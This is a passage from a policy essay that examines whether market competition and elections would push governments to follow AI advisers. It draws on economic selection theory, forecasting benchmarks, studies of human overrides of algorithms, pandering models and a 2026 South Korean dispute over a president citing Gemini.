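Later work has narrowed the investor result further. Kogan, Ross and colleagues, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, prove that it holds if investors' incomes or their aversion to risk stay within bounds, and that it can't be extended much further. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, finds that a market with very many traders can favour lucky ones with wrong beliefs over skilled ones with right beliefs. In that model, prices still end up accurate, even when the traders who judged best have gone.

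Research on organisations supports this. The introduction to a journal's special issue, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a company's results combine skill and luck. If luck tends to persist from year to year and is occasionally extreme, the best results come mostly from luck, and selection works against the most skilled companies. A country that finds oil has this kind of persistent luck. The introduction also covers Barnett's work on large organisations, which can survive as weak competitors because their size and standing protect them. A national government has more of that protection than almost any company.

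### Evidence from companies

Competition does not quickly eliminate all unproductive companies. If it did, companies in the same industry would be about equally productive, but they differ widely. In his 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reported that within narrowly defined American industries, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity typically made almost twice as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same labour, materials and equipment. In China and India, the gap was more than five to one.

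Syverson also found that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, and his own research on ready-mixed concrete suggests that this effect is stronger where customers can easily switch suppliers. Concrete sets quickly, so builders have to buy it nearby, and they can switch more easily where many plants are close together. Fewer very unproductive plants remain in those areas.

A factory can be less productive than others because it has old machines or a bad location, so a productivity gap doesn't prove that anyone is ignoring good advice. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of advice directly in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India*, published in 2013. They worked with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai and gave a randomly chosen group of plants several months of free help from a consulting firm. The consultants introduced 38 management practices, most of them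 standard elsewhere, such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and keeping track of stock. Productivity in these plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants.

The advice was valuable and hardly secret, yet the firms had stayed in business for years without it. According to Bloom and colleagues, many owners had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. Better-managed rivals had not driven them out, because a firm could expand only as far as its directors' time allowed, which illustrates Winter's point about growth. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives were available to run plants.

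The researchers went back in 2017. *Do Management Interventions Last?* reports that the plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. These plants were still clearly better managed than the control plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread from one firm to another. So removal and imitation had had little effect in nearly a decade, even though a gain of 17% was available. With only 17 firms in one industry, the experiment can't show how typical this is, but it is a serious problem for the assumption that a large advantage will spread by itself.

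Machines have displaced human judgement much faster in market making on stock exchanges. A market maker continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. On the New York Stock Exchange, specialists long did this job, standing on the trading floor and handling the orders for particular shares. A specialist whose price is a few seconds out of date can lose money to a faster trader, who buys from him at the old price and sells at the new one. As in the theory, the other trader profits from the specialist's mistake.

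The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in a 2010 paper on the structure of the stock market that the New York exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. Most of the rest had gone to electronic markets. The average time to carry out a small order fell from about ten seconds to less than one. In 2008, the exchange replaced the role of specialist with one designed for firms that trade by computer.

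New federal rules helped competition achieve this. They required brokers to respect the best price on offer anywhere if a computer could accept it immediately, but prices that a person had to confirm by hand lost this protection. The rules in effect favored the owners of electronic trading systems, and traders moved to those systems within a few years.

### How far do governments meet the conditions?

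The theory and evidence suggest that selection is strong where competitors make frequent decisions, others can see and compare the results, nobody has much slack to absorb losses, and better competitors can easily enter. Market making has all of these features. The Indian weaving firms lacked several of them. An owner could not easily see what better management would have earned him, and good firms could not expand quickly enough to take his customers.

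The investor in the example stakes all her savings on every decision, while a government risks only a small part of its position on most of its decisions. The table's 228 years would shrink to less than five if a government made fifty independent decisions a year that mattered as much as the investor's, but most of them matter much less. The decisions that can ruin a government, such as its response to a pandemic or a banking crisis, may come once in a generation. If competition is going to force governments to defer within the next few decades, much of the effect that the theory attributes to removal will have to come from imitation and fear of falling behind.

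Comparing a policy with its alternatives is harder still. Alchian argued that trial and error leads towards the best choice only if people can compare what they did with what they might have done, and that a changing environment makes this impossible. A finance minister cannot rerun a year with a different deficit. She can look at other countries, but they differ in size, trade and luck. Forecasts are easier to grade than policies, so AI systems could build a convincing record as forecasters long before anyone had comparable evidence about the policies they recommend.

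Governments could quickly make overrides visible by publishing what their AI advisers recommended, as in Carl Shulman's HonestGPT example. Everyone could then see each override on the day it happened, but they would still have to wait to learn whether it was a mistake, and the minister responsible might have left office by then.

Governments differ most from Friedman's businesses in how much slack they have. A company that loses money needs outsiders to keep it going, whereas a government can raise taxes or borrow. Citizens can't easily leave, and a rich country can tolerate poor policy for decades. How easily new competitors can enter depends on the contest. Founding a new state to compete with a badly run one is almost impossible, and even terribly governed states rarely cease to exist. A new party can enter an election much more easily, though voters then have to notice that it would govern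 better.

Some parts of government are much more like the stock exchange. A debt office sells bonds at regular auctions, and a central bank's trading desk buys and sells currencies against professionals who will profit from any price it gets wrong. A cyber-defence team faces attackers every day and learns quickly when it has failed. If an AI system did these jobs better than people, an agency that insisted on human judgement would have losses to explain within months, whereas a minister deciding whether to build a railway could overrule the same system for her whole career.

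## Is AI advice better than officials' judgement, and does overriding it do harm?

The argument assumes that AI systems give better policy advice than officials' own judgement (premise 1) and that officials cannot tell which recommendations to reject (premise 5). The evidence on both comes mostly from tasks that are easier to score than a minister's decisions.

### Forecasting events

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots. In the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four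 of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 contest still finished above every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The system searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

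This second result is weaker than the first. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute was comparing improving machines with a human score that hadn't been updated since. Good Judgment has a stake in this, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies another weakness. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. On those questions, 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it.

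However, the Metaculus professionals were competing live, and at least one sceptic has changed his mind. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close. Bots then held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to humans and bots. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

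Superforecasters are also much harder to match than officials. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple extrapolation from past trends was more accurate than the typical expert. An AI system that matches the best forecasters is therefore probably much better than most ministers at predicting, for example, whether a ceasefire will hold until March.

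### Predicting what a policy will do

A minister usually needs a different kind of forecast, one that compares what will happen if she adopts a policy with what would happen if she didn't. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether AI can predict this. Vivalt gave AI models the detailed plans that economists often publish before they run a trial, and asked them to predict the results. The papers all came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models had no web access. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

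Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person). On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.8 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082, or 1.2 points. Both errors are small partly because most policies have small effects, so even a guess of zero is rarely far off. But Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always guessing zero.

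The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to accompany larger errors. This matters for premise 5 because officials who can't find flaws in a forecast themselves can still see where it is uncertain and have their staff check there.

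Vivalt did not compare the models with people, and notes that trials with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with experts, using 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many interventions at once. The model's predictions tracked 606 measured effects about as closely as the experts' pooled forecasts did. In the paper's main set of experiments, though, the predictions consistently overestimated effect sizes. A minister who relied on such predictions might pay for a programme that works but isn't worth its cost.

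Other tests have gone badly. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) covers two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, using methods ranging from information to cash. Language models failed to reproduce how these methods changed people's behaviour, even after training on related trials and a pilot of the trial itself. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast American inflation in real time and found the forecasts largely inaccurate and stale. When they prompted it to forecast as if from an earlier date, it did about as well as standard forecasts, presumably because its training data included what happened next. A government that tests an AI adviser on its own past decisions could be misled in the same way.

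### Contested questions and untried proposals

Ministers spend much of their time on questions that divide economists along political lines, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 10,490 findings from leading journals, asking whether each effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. Supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers in 1,056 of these cases. Proprietary models got 60.8% of those right, compared with 74.5% of the other findings.

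The models' mistakes also tended to lean towards intervention. Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the published evidence favoured the interventionist answer than when it favoured the market one. The gap averaged 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. Across all the models, it was about 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude leaned slightly the other way.

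Knowing about a lean like this helps an official who wants to override selectively, because she knows which health recommendations to check more carefully. But the lean weakens the check that Bryson and Shulman both suggested, consulting several independent systems. If 17 of 20 models lean the same way, their agreement on a contested question is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Models have done even worse at choosing between untried proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

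*TASTE* is only indirect evidence about policy, since its proposals were for research. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The test also counts the researchers' preference as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

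The result was very different in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which let models learn as they went along. Each model designed an AI experiment, saw the outcome and designed the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The two tests differ in several ways, but the feedback is probably important, and a minister choosing between two pension reforms gets very little of it.

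Premise 1 is therefore probably true already for forecasts whose outcomes will be known within months, and may be true for the measured effects of well-defined programmes. It is unproven for whole recommendations. Nobody appears to have compared the results of a long run of ministers' decisions with those of what an AI system would have recommended. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even on more ordinary office work, none of six models met the research organisation Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

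### What happens when people override

Even if AI advice is better on average than officials' judgement, whether officials should always follow it depends on what happens when they override it. Most studies of overrides look at people who decide many similar cases with software simpler than today's AI models. In most of these studies, overriding the software did harm.

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied hiring for low-skilled service jobs at 15 companies. After the companies introduced a test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner their hires left. The companies later hired some of the green applicants whom managers had passed over, and these workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants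 chosen ahead of them.

Bail is harder to study, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to keep him there. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) got around this by comparing judges who received similar cases more or less at random. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seem to have made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

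Some officials can also spot a machine's mistakes without being warned. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, and a technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. The call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information, including what the caller had told them.

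Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

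If governments behaved like the people in these experiments, a government that used AI and overrode it as often and as well as they did would beat a government without AI but lose to one that always followed the AI's advice. A government staffed by people like the best 10% of bail judges would beat all three. Premise 5 is false for those judges and apparently for the hotline screeners, but it may be roughly true for most people.

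### When overriding pays

How much a good override is worth depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Imagine a minister who faces a long series of yes-or-no decisions, each with a right answer. Her AI adviser is right 80% of the time and she is right 65% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

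0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.41.

So the minister and the adviser disagree on 41 of every 100 decisions. The adviser is right in 28 of those, or 68%, and the minister in 13. Her government gets 65% of its decisions right if she always overrides the adviser, and 80% if she always defers.

Now suppose she overrides the adviser in only a third of their disagreements, and is right in 60% of those cases. In about 13.7 overrides per 100 decisions, she corrects 8.2 mistakes and spoils 5.5 good recommendations, so her government gets 82.7% of decisions right. To improve on the adviser, she only has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

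She has fewer chances to correct the adviser as it improves. She can correct at most the share of decisions that the adviser gets wrong and she gets right. With the 80% adviser, this is 0.20 × 0.65, or 13% of decisions. With an adviser that is right 97% of the time, it is 0.03 × 0.65, or about 2%.

| What the minister does when they disagree | Decisions right, 80% adviser | Decisions right, 97% adviser |
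|---|---|---|
| Always overrides | 65% | 65% |
| Overrides a third of the time, at random | 75% | 86% |
| Always defers | 80% | 97% |
| Overrides a third of the time, choosing well | 82.7% | 89% at most |
| Overrides only when she is right | 93% | 99% |

The fourth row shows how overriding can help with a weaker adviser but do harm with a better one. She disagrees with the 97% adviser in 36 of every 100 decisions and is right in only about two of them. If she still overrode it in a third of those disagreements, she would spoil at least ten good recommendations, even if she caught both mistakes. To gain anything, she would have to give up nearly all her overrides and be right about the few she kept.

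Competition would therefore reward governments whose officials override well, until the adviser is nearly always right. Before then, a government that always defers can fall as much as 13 points behind a rival whose officials can spot the mistakes. Few officials may have that skill, since most of the bail judges resemble the minister in the second row. But a government can look for officials who have it by recording every override and later checking the result. This is practical for bail or hiring, where there are thousands of cases and results arrive within months. A minister who makes three big decisions a year will leave office long before she has made enough of them to show whether she has the skill.

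Two of the assumptions could change the result substantially. First, a minister's errors are often not independent of her adviser's, because both may rely on the same treasury figures. If she were right in only 40% of the cases that the adviser gets wrong, perfect overriding would add 8 points to the weaker adviser's score instead of 13. Second, the calculation counts all decisions equally. If one of the 97% adviser's rare mistakes would start a war, a minister who can recognise that mistake is worth having, even if she makes several minor decisions worse.

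### Why disputes over ends have no score

The calculation also assumes that every decision has a right answer, and many political decisions don't. Two judges might both accept an algorithm's forecast that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing his court date, yet one releases him and the other keeps him in jail because they disagree about how much a missed hearing matters compared with weeks of his freedom. If the algorithm recommends release whenever the risk is below some cut-off, whoever chose the cut-off has already decided how to weigh one against the other.

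The hiring study has a mild version of this problem. It measured managers' performance mainly by how long their workers stayed. A manager who cared more about having someone cheerful at the front desk may have got what she wanted from some hires who left sooner.

The transport minister's choice between the marsh and cheap commuting has no score either. Researchers could measure how often the adviser's answer matches the public's, but that would only measure agreement, as in *TASTE*.

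If an AI adviser gives only a final recommendation, it is hard to tell whether a minister who rejects it disputes its forecasts or its priorities. If it listed its forecasts separately from the weight it gave each outcome, the minister could say which she rejected. Her department could later check whether she was right about the forecasts, but she would have to defend her choice of weights herself.

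## Do elections punish governments that ignore better advice?

Elections would effectively force governments to follow AI advice only if governments that override good advice lost elections more often than governments that follow it. For that to happen, voters would have to want good results, learn about the results before they vote, and blame or credit the right people.

### Why well-informed leaders pander

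A leader panders when she chooses the policy voters favour even though she has better information than they do, and it indicates that another policy would serve them better. Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who denounced a plan to make university teachers swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing a hard re-election fight in 1950, he proposed that all state employees swear they weren't Communists. His later writings show that he expected the oath to be ineffective.

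*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) shows how this can happen even when a leader knows which policy is best. Suppose a prime minister has to decide whether to raise the pension age. Most voters think a rise is unnecessary, but her adviser has convinced her that it is needed, and the adviser is right.

She values choosing the right policy at 1 and another term in office at δ. There is a probability *q* that voters learn before the election which policy was right. If they do, they re-elect her only if she chose it. If they learn nothing, they re-elect her only if she chose the popular policy, because they can't tell whether she shares their interests or is serving someone else's. Her expected payoffs are then:

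- 1 + δ*q* if she raises the pension age, because she is re-elected only if voters learn she was right;
- δ(1 − *q*) if she leaves it alone, because she is re-elected unless voters learn she was wrong.

She panders if the second is larger, that is, if δ(1 − 2*q*) > 1. The table shows her payoffs when she values another term 2.5 times as much as getting this decision right.

| Chance that voters learn in time (*q*) | Payoff from the right policy | Payoff from the popular policy | Her choice |
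|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.50 | Popular |
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.25 | Popular |
| 20% | 1.50 | 2.00 | Popular |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.75 | Either |
| 40% | 2.00 | 1.50 | Right |
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.25 | Right |

A better adviser wouldn't change these numbers, since she already knows the right answer. They depend on how soon voters find out, and the benefits of a higher pension age may take fifteen years to show.

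If this decision mattered five times as much to her, she would raise the pension age even with no chance that voters would learn in time. But they would then vote her out for following good advice.

Elections work much better when a policy's results appear quickly. If *q* is above 40% in this example, elections can induce even a leader who prefers the wrong policy to choose the right one, because her expected loss from exposure is greater than the 1 she gains from getting her way.

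Elected leaders also have less reason to find out which policy is best. Maskin and Tirole show that a politician who risks her job by acting on expert information is less willing to pay for it than an official who can't be voted out. She may prefer to pay for opinion polls instead. A prime minister might likewise use an excellent AI system to learn what voters believe about pensions, without checking whether those beliefs are correct.

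Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published an earlier model in 2001, in which voters doubt a leader's competence rather than her motives. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, builds on it. Competent leaders always know the right policy, while weaker leaders have information that is only usually right. Suppose voters think the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right, and a weaker leader's information is correct 70% of the time. If all leaders followed their information, competent leaders would choose the popular policy 60% of the time and weaker leaders 54%, so an unpopular choice is slight evidence of incompetence.

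A weaker leader whose information favours the unpopular policy can be only 61% sure that it is right, so she may choose the popular one to look more competent. A competent leader doesn't, because she would be giving up a policy she knows will succeed. Devdariani finds that weaker leaders pander less as their information improves, and stop once it is accurate enough. AI advice could therefore make leaders who are unsure of their judgement more willing to choose unpopular policies, but it wouldn't help much where voters suspect a leader's motives.

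### What changes if voters can see the advice

Carl Shulman's imagined HonestGPT would give voters the same advice it gives their leaders. Maskin and Tirole think independent evaluators can help voters learn whether a decision was right, which raises *q*. Public advice could also change which policy is popular before the leader decides.

Suppose voters are 60% confident that the pension age should stay where it is. An adviser that they believe is right 80% of the time recommends raising it. By Bayes' rule, they should now give the rise a probability of

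(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73.

The rise is now the popular policy, so a prime minister who panders will choose it. If voters had started out 90% confident that the pension age should not change, the same recommendation would have left them only 31% confident in the rise, and she would leave the age unchanged. In this example, the advice persuades voters only if they trust the adviser's accuracy more than their own opinion.

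If the AI's advice wins voters over, pandering to them and deferring to the AI lead to the same decision. Elections would then put pressure on the prime minister to defer, even when she had good private reasons to override the advice.

Advice that is sometimes wrong can also make pandering worse. Snyder describes a 2010 model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, in which unbiased but fallible media comment on a leader's decisions. Voters re-elect a leader who made a popular choice unless someone proves her wrong, and one who made an unpopular choice only if someone proves her right. Accurate commentary generally reduces pandering. But a leader considering a good, unpopular policy may fear that commentators will mistakenly condemn it, and so choose the popular one.

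Ashworth and Shotts found that commentators who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes leave a leader freer to do the right thing. A public AI adviser might similarly do less harm if it kept quiet about close calls. But voters would also have to pay attention to the adviser. In another of Devdariani's models, voters have to make an effort to learn about a policy's consequences, and they generally make more effort after an unpopular choice. This scrutiny can encourage honesty, but it can also lead a strong incumbent to play safe by choosing a popular policy that nobody will examine.

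### What voters reward

Disaster spending is a good test of whether voters reward sound policy, because researchers can estimate both what it achieves and how many votes it wins. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results across American counties from 1988 to 2004. They estimated that each dollar spent preparing for disasters, such as on flood control, prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

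Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but gave it no detectable reward for spending on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 a vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

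Slow results don't seem to be the whole explanation. Projects that began and finished within a single presidential term won no votes either, and neither did especially large ones. Even relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared benefits such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and brought a net benefit of about $4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the government may already have funded the most useful projects. Even a quarter of that net benefit would have justified the spending, but a president would have had little electoral reason to pursue it. Shulman thinks an AI adviser would have recommended pandemic prevention, which is the same kind of spending. An adviser whose only goal was the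 government's re-election might instead recommend sending out cheques after the outbreak.

Better information could change this. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study that attributed opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its benefits, rather than to a lack of experience of disasters. That supports Shulman's hope for a public adviser if voters who know more about flood defences also vote for the party that builds them.

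Voters seem to judge their state's taxes by comparison with those in neighbouring states. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, studied American governors between 1960 and 1989. A governor who raised taxes was more likely to lose office, but the effect roughly disappeared if neighbouring states raised theirs by the same amount. In one set of estimates, a governor with a 35% chance of losing would face a chance of nearly 60% after raising a well-off couple's income tax by $40. If neighbouring states did the same, the chance would stay at about 35%.

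The margins of error on these estimates are almost as large as the effects. Besley and Case also acknowledge that voters may simply have a sense of what tax rise is reasonable, which neighbours' taxes happen to track. Still, this kind of comparison could spread AI advice. Governors also seemed to copy their neighbours, raising taxes by roughly 10 to 15 cents for each dollar the neighbours added. If one state used AI to run its services more cheaply and cut taxes, governors nearby might have to follow. But few voters could judge how well their state has prepared for an earthquake as easily as they can read their yearly tax bill. Comparison also gives voters no reason to punish a government whose neighbours ignore the same advice.

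The pressure also varies over time. Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, they found that presidents follow public opinion most closely as re-election approaches. Presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A president who is safe or has little left to lose can more easily ignore the public, whether or not it agrees with the experts.

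### Brexit and the American tariffs

No government has faced an election over its refusal to follow an AI adviser. The nearest comparison is with governments that went against almost all economists. In a May 2016 Ipsos MORI poll of more than 600 British economists, 88% expected leaving the European Union and its single market to reduce growth over the following five years. David Cameron's government agreed and campaigned to stay, but voters chose to leave by 52% to 48%, and Cameron resigned.

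The economists who warned that Brexit would be costly appear to have been right. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that by 2025 Brexit had left national income 6% to 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Yet in 2019, Boris Johnson's Conservatives won their largest majority since 1987 after promising to "get Brexit done". At the time, Britain was still in the EU and most of the loss had not yet happened.

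In 2024, the Conservatives fell from 44% of the vote to 24% and lost power. This is weak evidence of a delayed punishment, because voters had many other reasons to remove them, including high inflation, long hospital waiting lists, parties in Downing Street during the pandemic, and Liz Truss's disastrous 2022 budget. Labour, which won, had also ruled out rejoining the single market, and Reform UK, led by the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage, took 14% of the vote.

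Even a loss of 6% to 8% is hard to see when it builds up over nine years, because it amounts to less than one percentage point of growth a year. Voters who compared Britain with its neighbours, as American voters seem to do with taxes, might not have noticed it either, because Germany stayed in the EU and barely grew between 2019 and 2024.

American tariffs are a similar case. When the University of Chicago asked leading economists in 2018 whether new tariffs on steel and aluminium would make Americans better off, none agreed. Donald Trump nevertheless campaigned on much broader tariffs in 2024, won, and imposed them in 2025. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans disapproved of the increases and 38% approved.

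The November 2026 midterm results alone can't show whether voters were punishing the president's party for the tariffs. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, under presidents with very different trade policies. The tariffs had also changed before the vote, since the Supreme Court struck down many of them in February 2026 and Trump replaced some under other laws. Voters who told pollsters they disapproved of tariffs may have based their vote on other issues, or may always have voted Democratic.

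Research on Trump's first-term tariffs gets closer to cause and effect by comparing places that the tariffs affected differently. Emily Blanchard, Chad Bown and Davin Chor found that Republicans lost support in 2018 in counties hit by other countries' retaliation, and estimated that the party lost about five House seats as a result. But David Autor and colleagues found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that areas whose industries the tariffs protected became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, although the tariffs had not created jobs there. Voters in those areas may have liked that someone had taken their side.

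Voters can also punish governments for problems those governments didn't cause. Devdariani describes how Georgians turned against their government after the national currency fell sharply from late 2014, making it harder to repay loans in dollars. The dollar was rising against all currencies, and an independent central bank was responsible for Georgia's exchange rate. A government that followed excellent advice could lose office in the same way, and its successor might blame the advice.

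### Could 5% of voters make the difference?

Elections may punish governments that ignore better advice even if most voters don't follow the evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggested that if 5% of voters took AI assessments of the parties seriously and switched their votes accordingly, the political effect could be "absolutely enormous".

Suppose these voters would otherwise have split evenly, with 2.5% of the electorate supporting each party. If they all move to one party, it gains 2.5 points and its rival loses 2.5, so the margin shifts by 5 points. The table applies this to some recent national elections.

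| Election | Winner's lead in votes (points) | Lead after a 5-point shift to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, president, 2022 | 0.7 | −4.3 |
| United States, president, 2024 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Brazil, president, 2022 (second round) | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Canada, parliament, 2025 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| United States, president, 2020 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| United Kingdom, parliament, 2024 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom, parliament, 2019 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

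The shift would have put the runner-up ahead in five of the seven. Where the total vote doesn't decide who governs, a smaller shift can be enough. In 2020, Joe Biden won Wisconsin, the state that gave him his Electoral College majority, by only 0.6 points.

So Shulman is right about close elections if the 5% all vote for the same party. They might not, since voters who accept the same forecasts can still want different things. If 70% of this group chose one party and 30% the other, the margin would shift by only 2 points, which would still have reversed the 2024 American popular vote but not the Canadian one.

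The rest of the electorate may also react. A voter who switches from the government to the opposition changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If raising the pension age won the prime minister all of the 5% but drove another 3% of voters from her party to its rival, her margin would gain 5 points and lose 6. An AI adviser whose only goal was her re-election would tell her to leave the pension age alone.

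## How do voters react to leaders who follow AI advice?

Carl Shulman expects politicians to fear going against a trusted AI adviser because voters will blame them if things go wrong. This assumes that voters want their leaders to listen to AI. So far, the best-known political rows over chatbots have been about leaders who used one rather than ignored one. Voters also seem to care a lot whether AI advises or decides.

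### The president who asked Gemini

On 2 October 2026, South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with a Prosecution Service and a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. On 20 October the agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. Lee was also breaking with custom, as no prosecutor general had attended a Cabinet meeting in 25 years, according to Guancha's *On affairs of state, Lee Jae-myung: I asked AI* (2026), which cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo.

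The next day, Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer called the case against attendance unconstitutional and sophistry. NewsTomato's *I asked AI* (2026) lists the provisions Lee relied on. The constitution gives executive power to a government headed by the president, and the Government Organization Act lets the president supervise government agencies and allows the heads of important agencies to attend Cabinet meetings.

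*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) recounts how Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won, of the main opposition party, got a warning that attendance could make the investigators look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, who also got a contrary answer, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked about Lee's criminal trials, suspended since he took office, and reported getting the answer that they should resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller party, asked, "why not just replace the president with Gemini?"

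President Lee replied that he had already known the answer and had posted Gemini's response to show how badly the criticism fitted the facts. His press secretary said Lee had only checked the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. The press secretary added that Lee had made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October (Park, 2026, *President is not leaning on AI to govern*).

If that is right, Lee had already made his decision and wanted something that sounded impartial to support it, so he wasn't deferring to Gemini. He doesn't seem to have thought the model infallible either, since in April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini's answers sometimes missed the point.

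Some of the AI answers conflict less than they seem to, because an investigator's attendance could be lawful and still damage public trust. A civic group close to the ruling party made roughly this point without using AI, saying that the president's power to supervise agencies did not justify having their chiefs attend. Gemini's answer to the Chosun Ilbo came closer to a real contradiction. The newspaper asked whether the arrangement was right, and Gemini said that these officials do not, in principle, attend.

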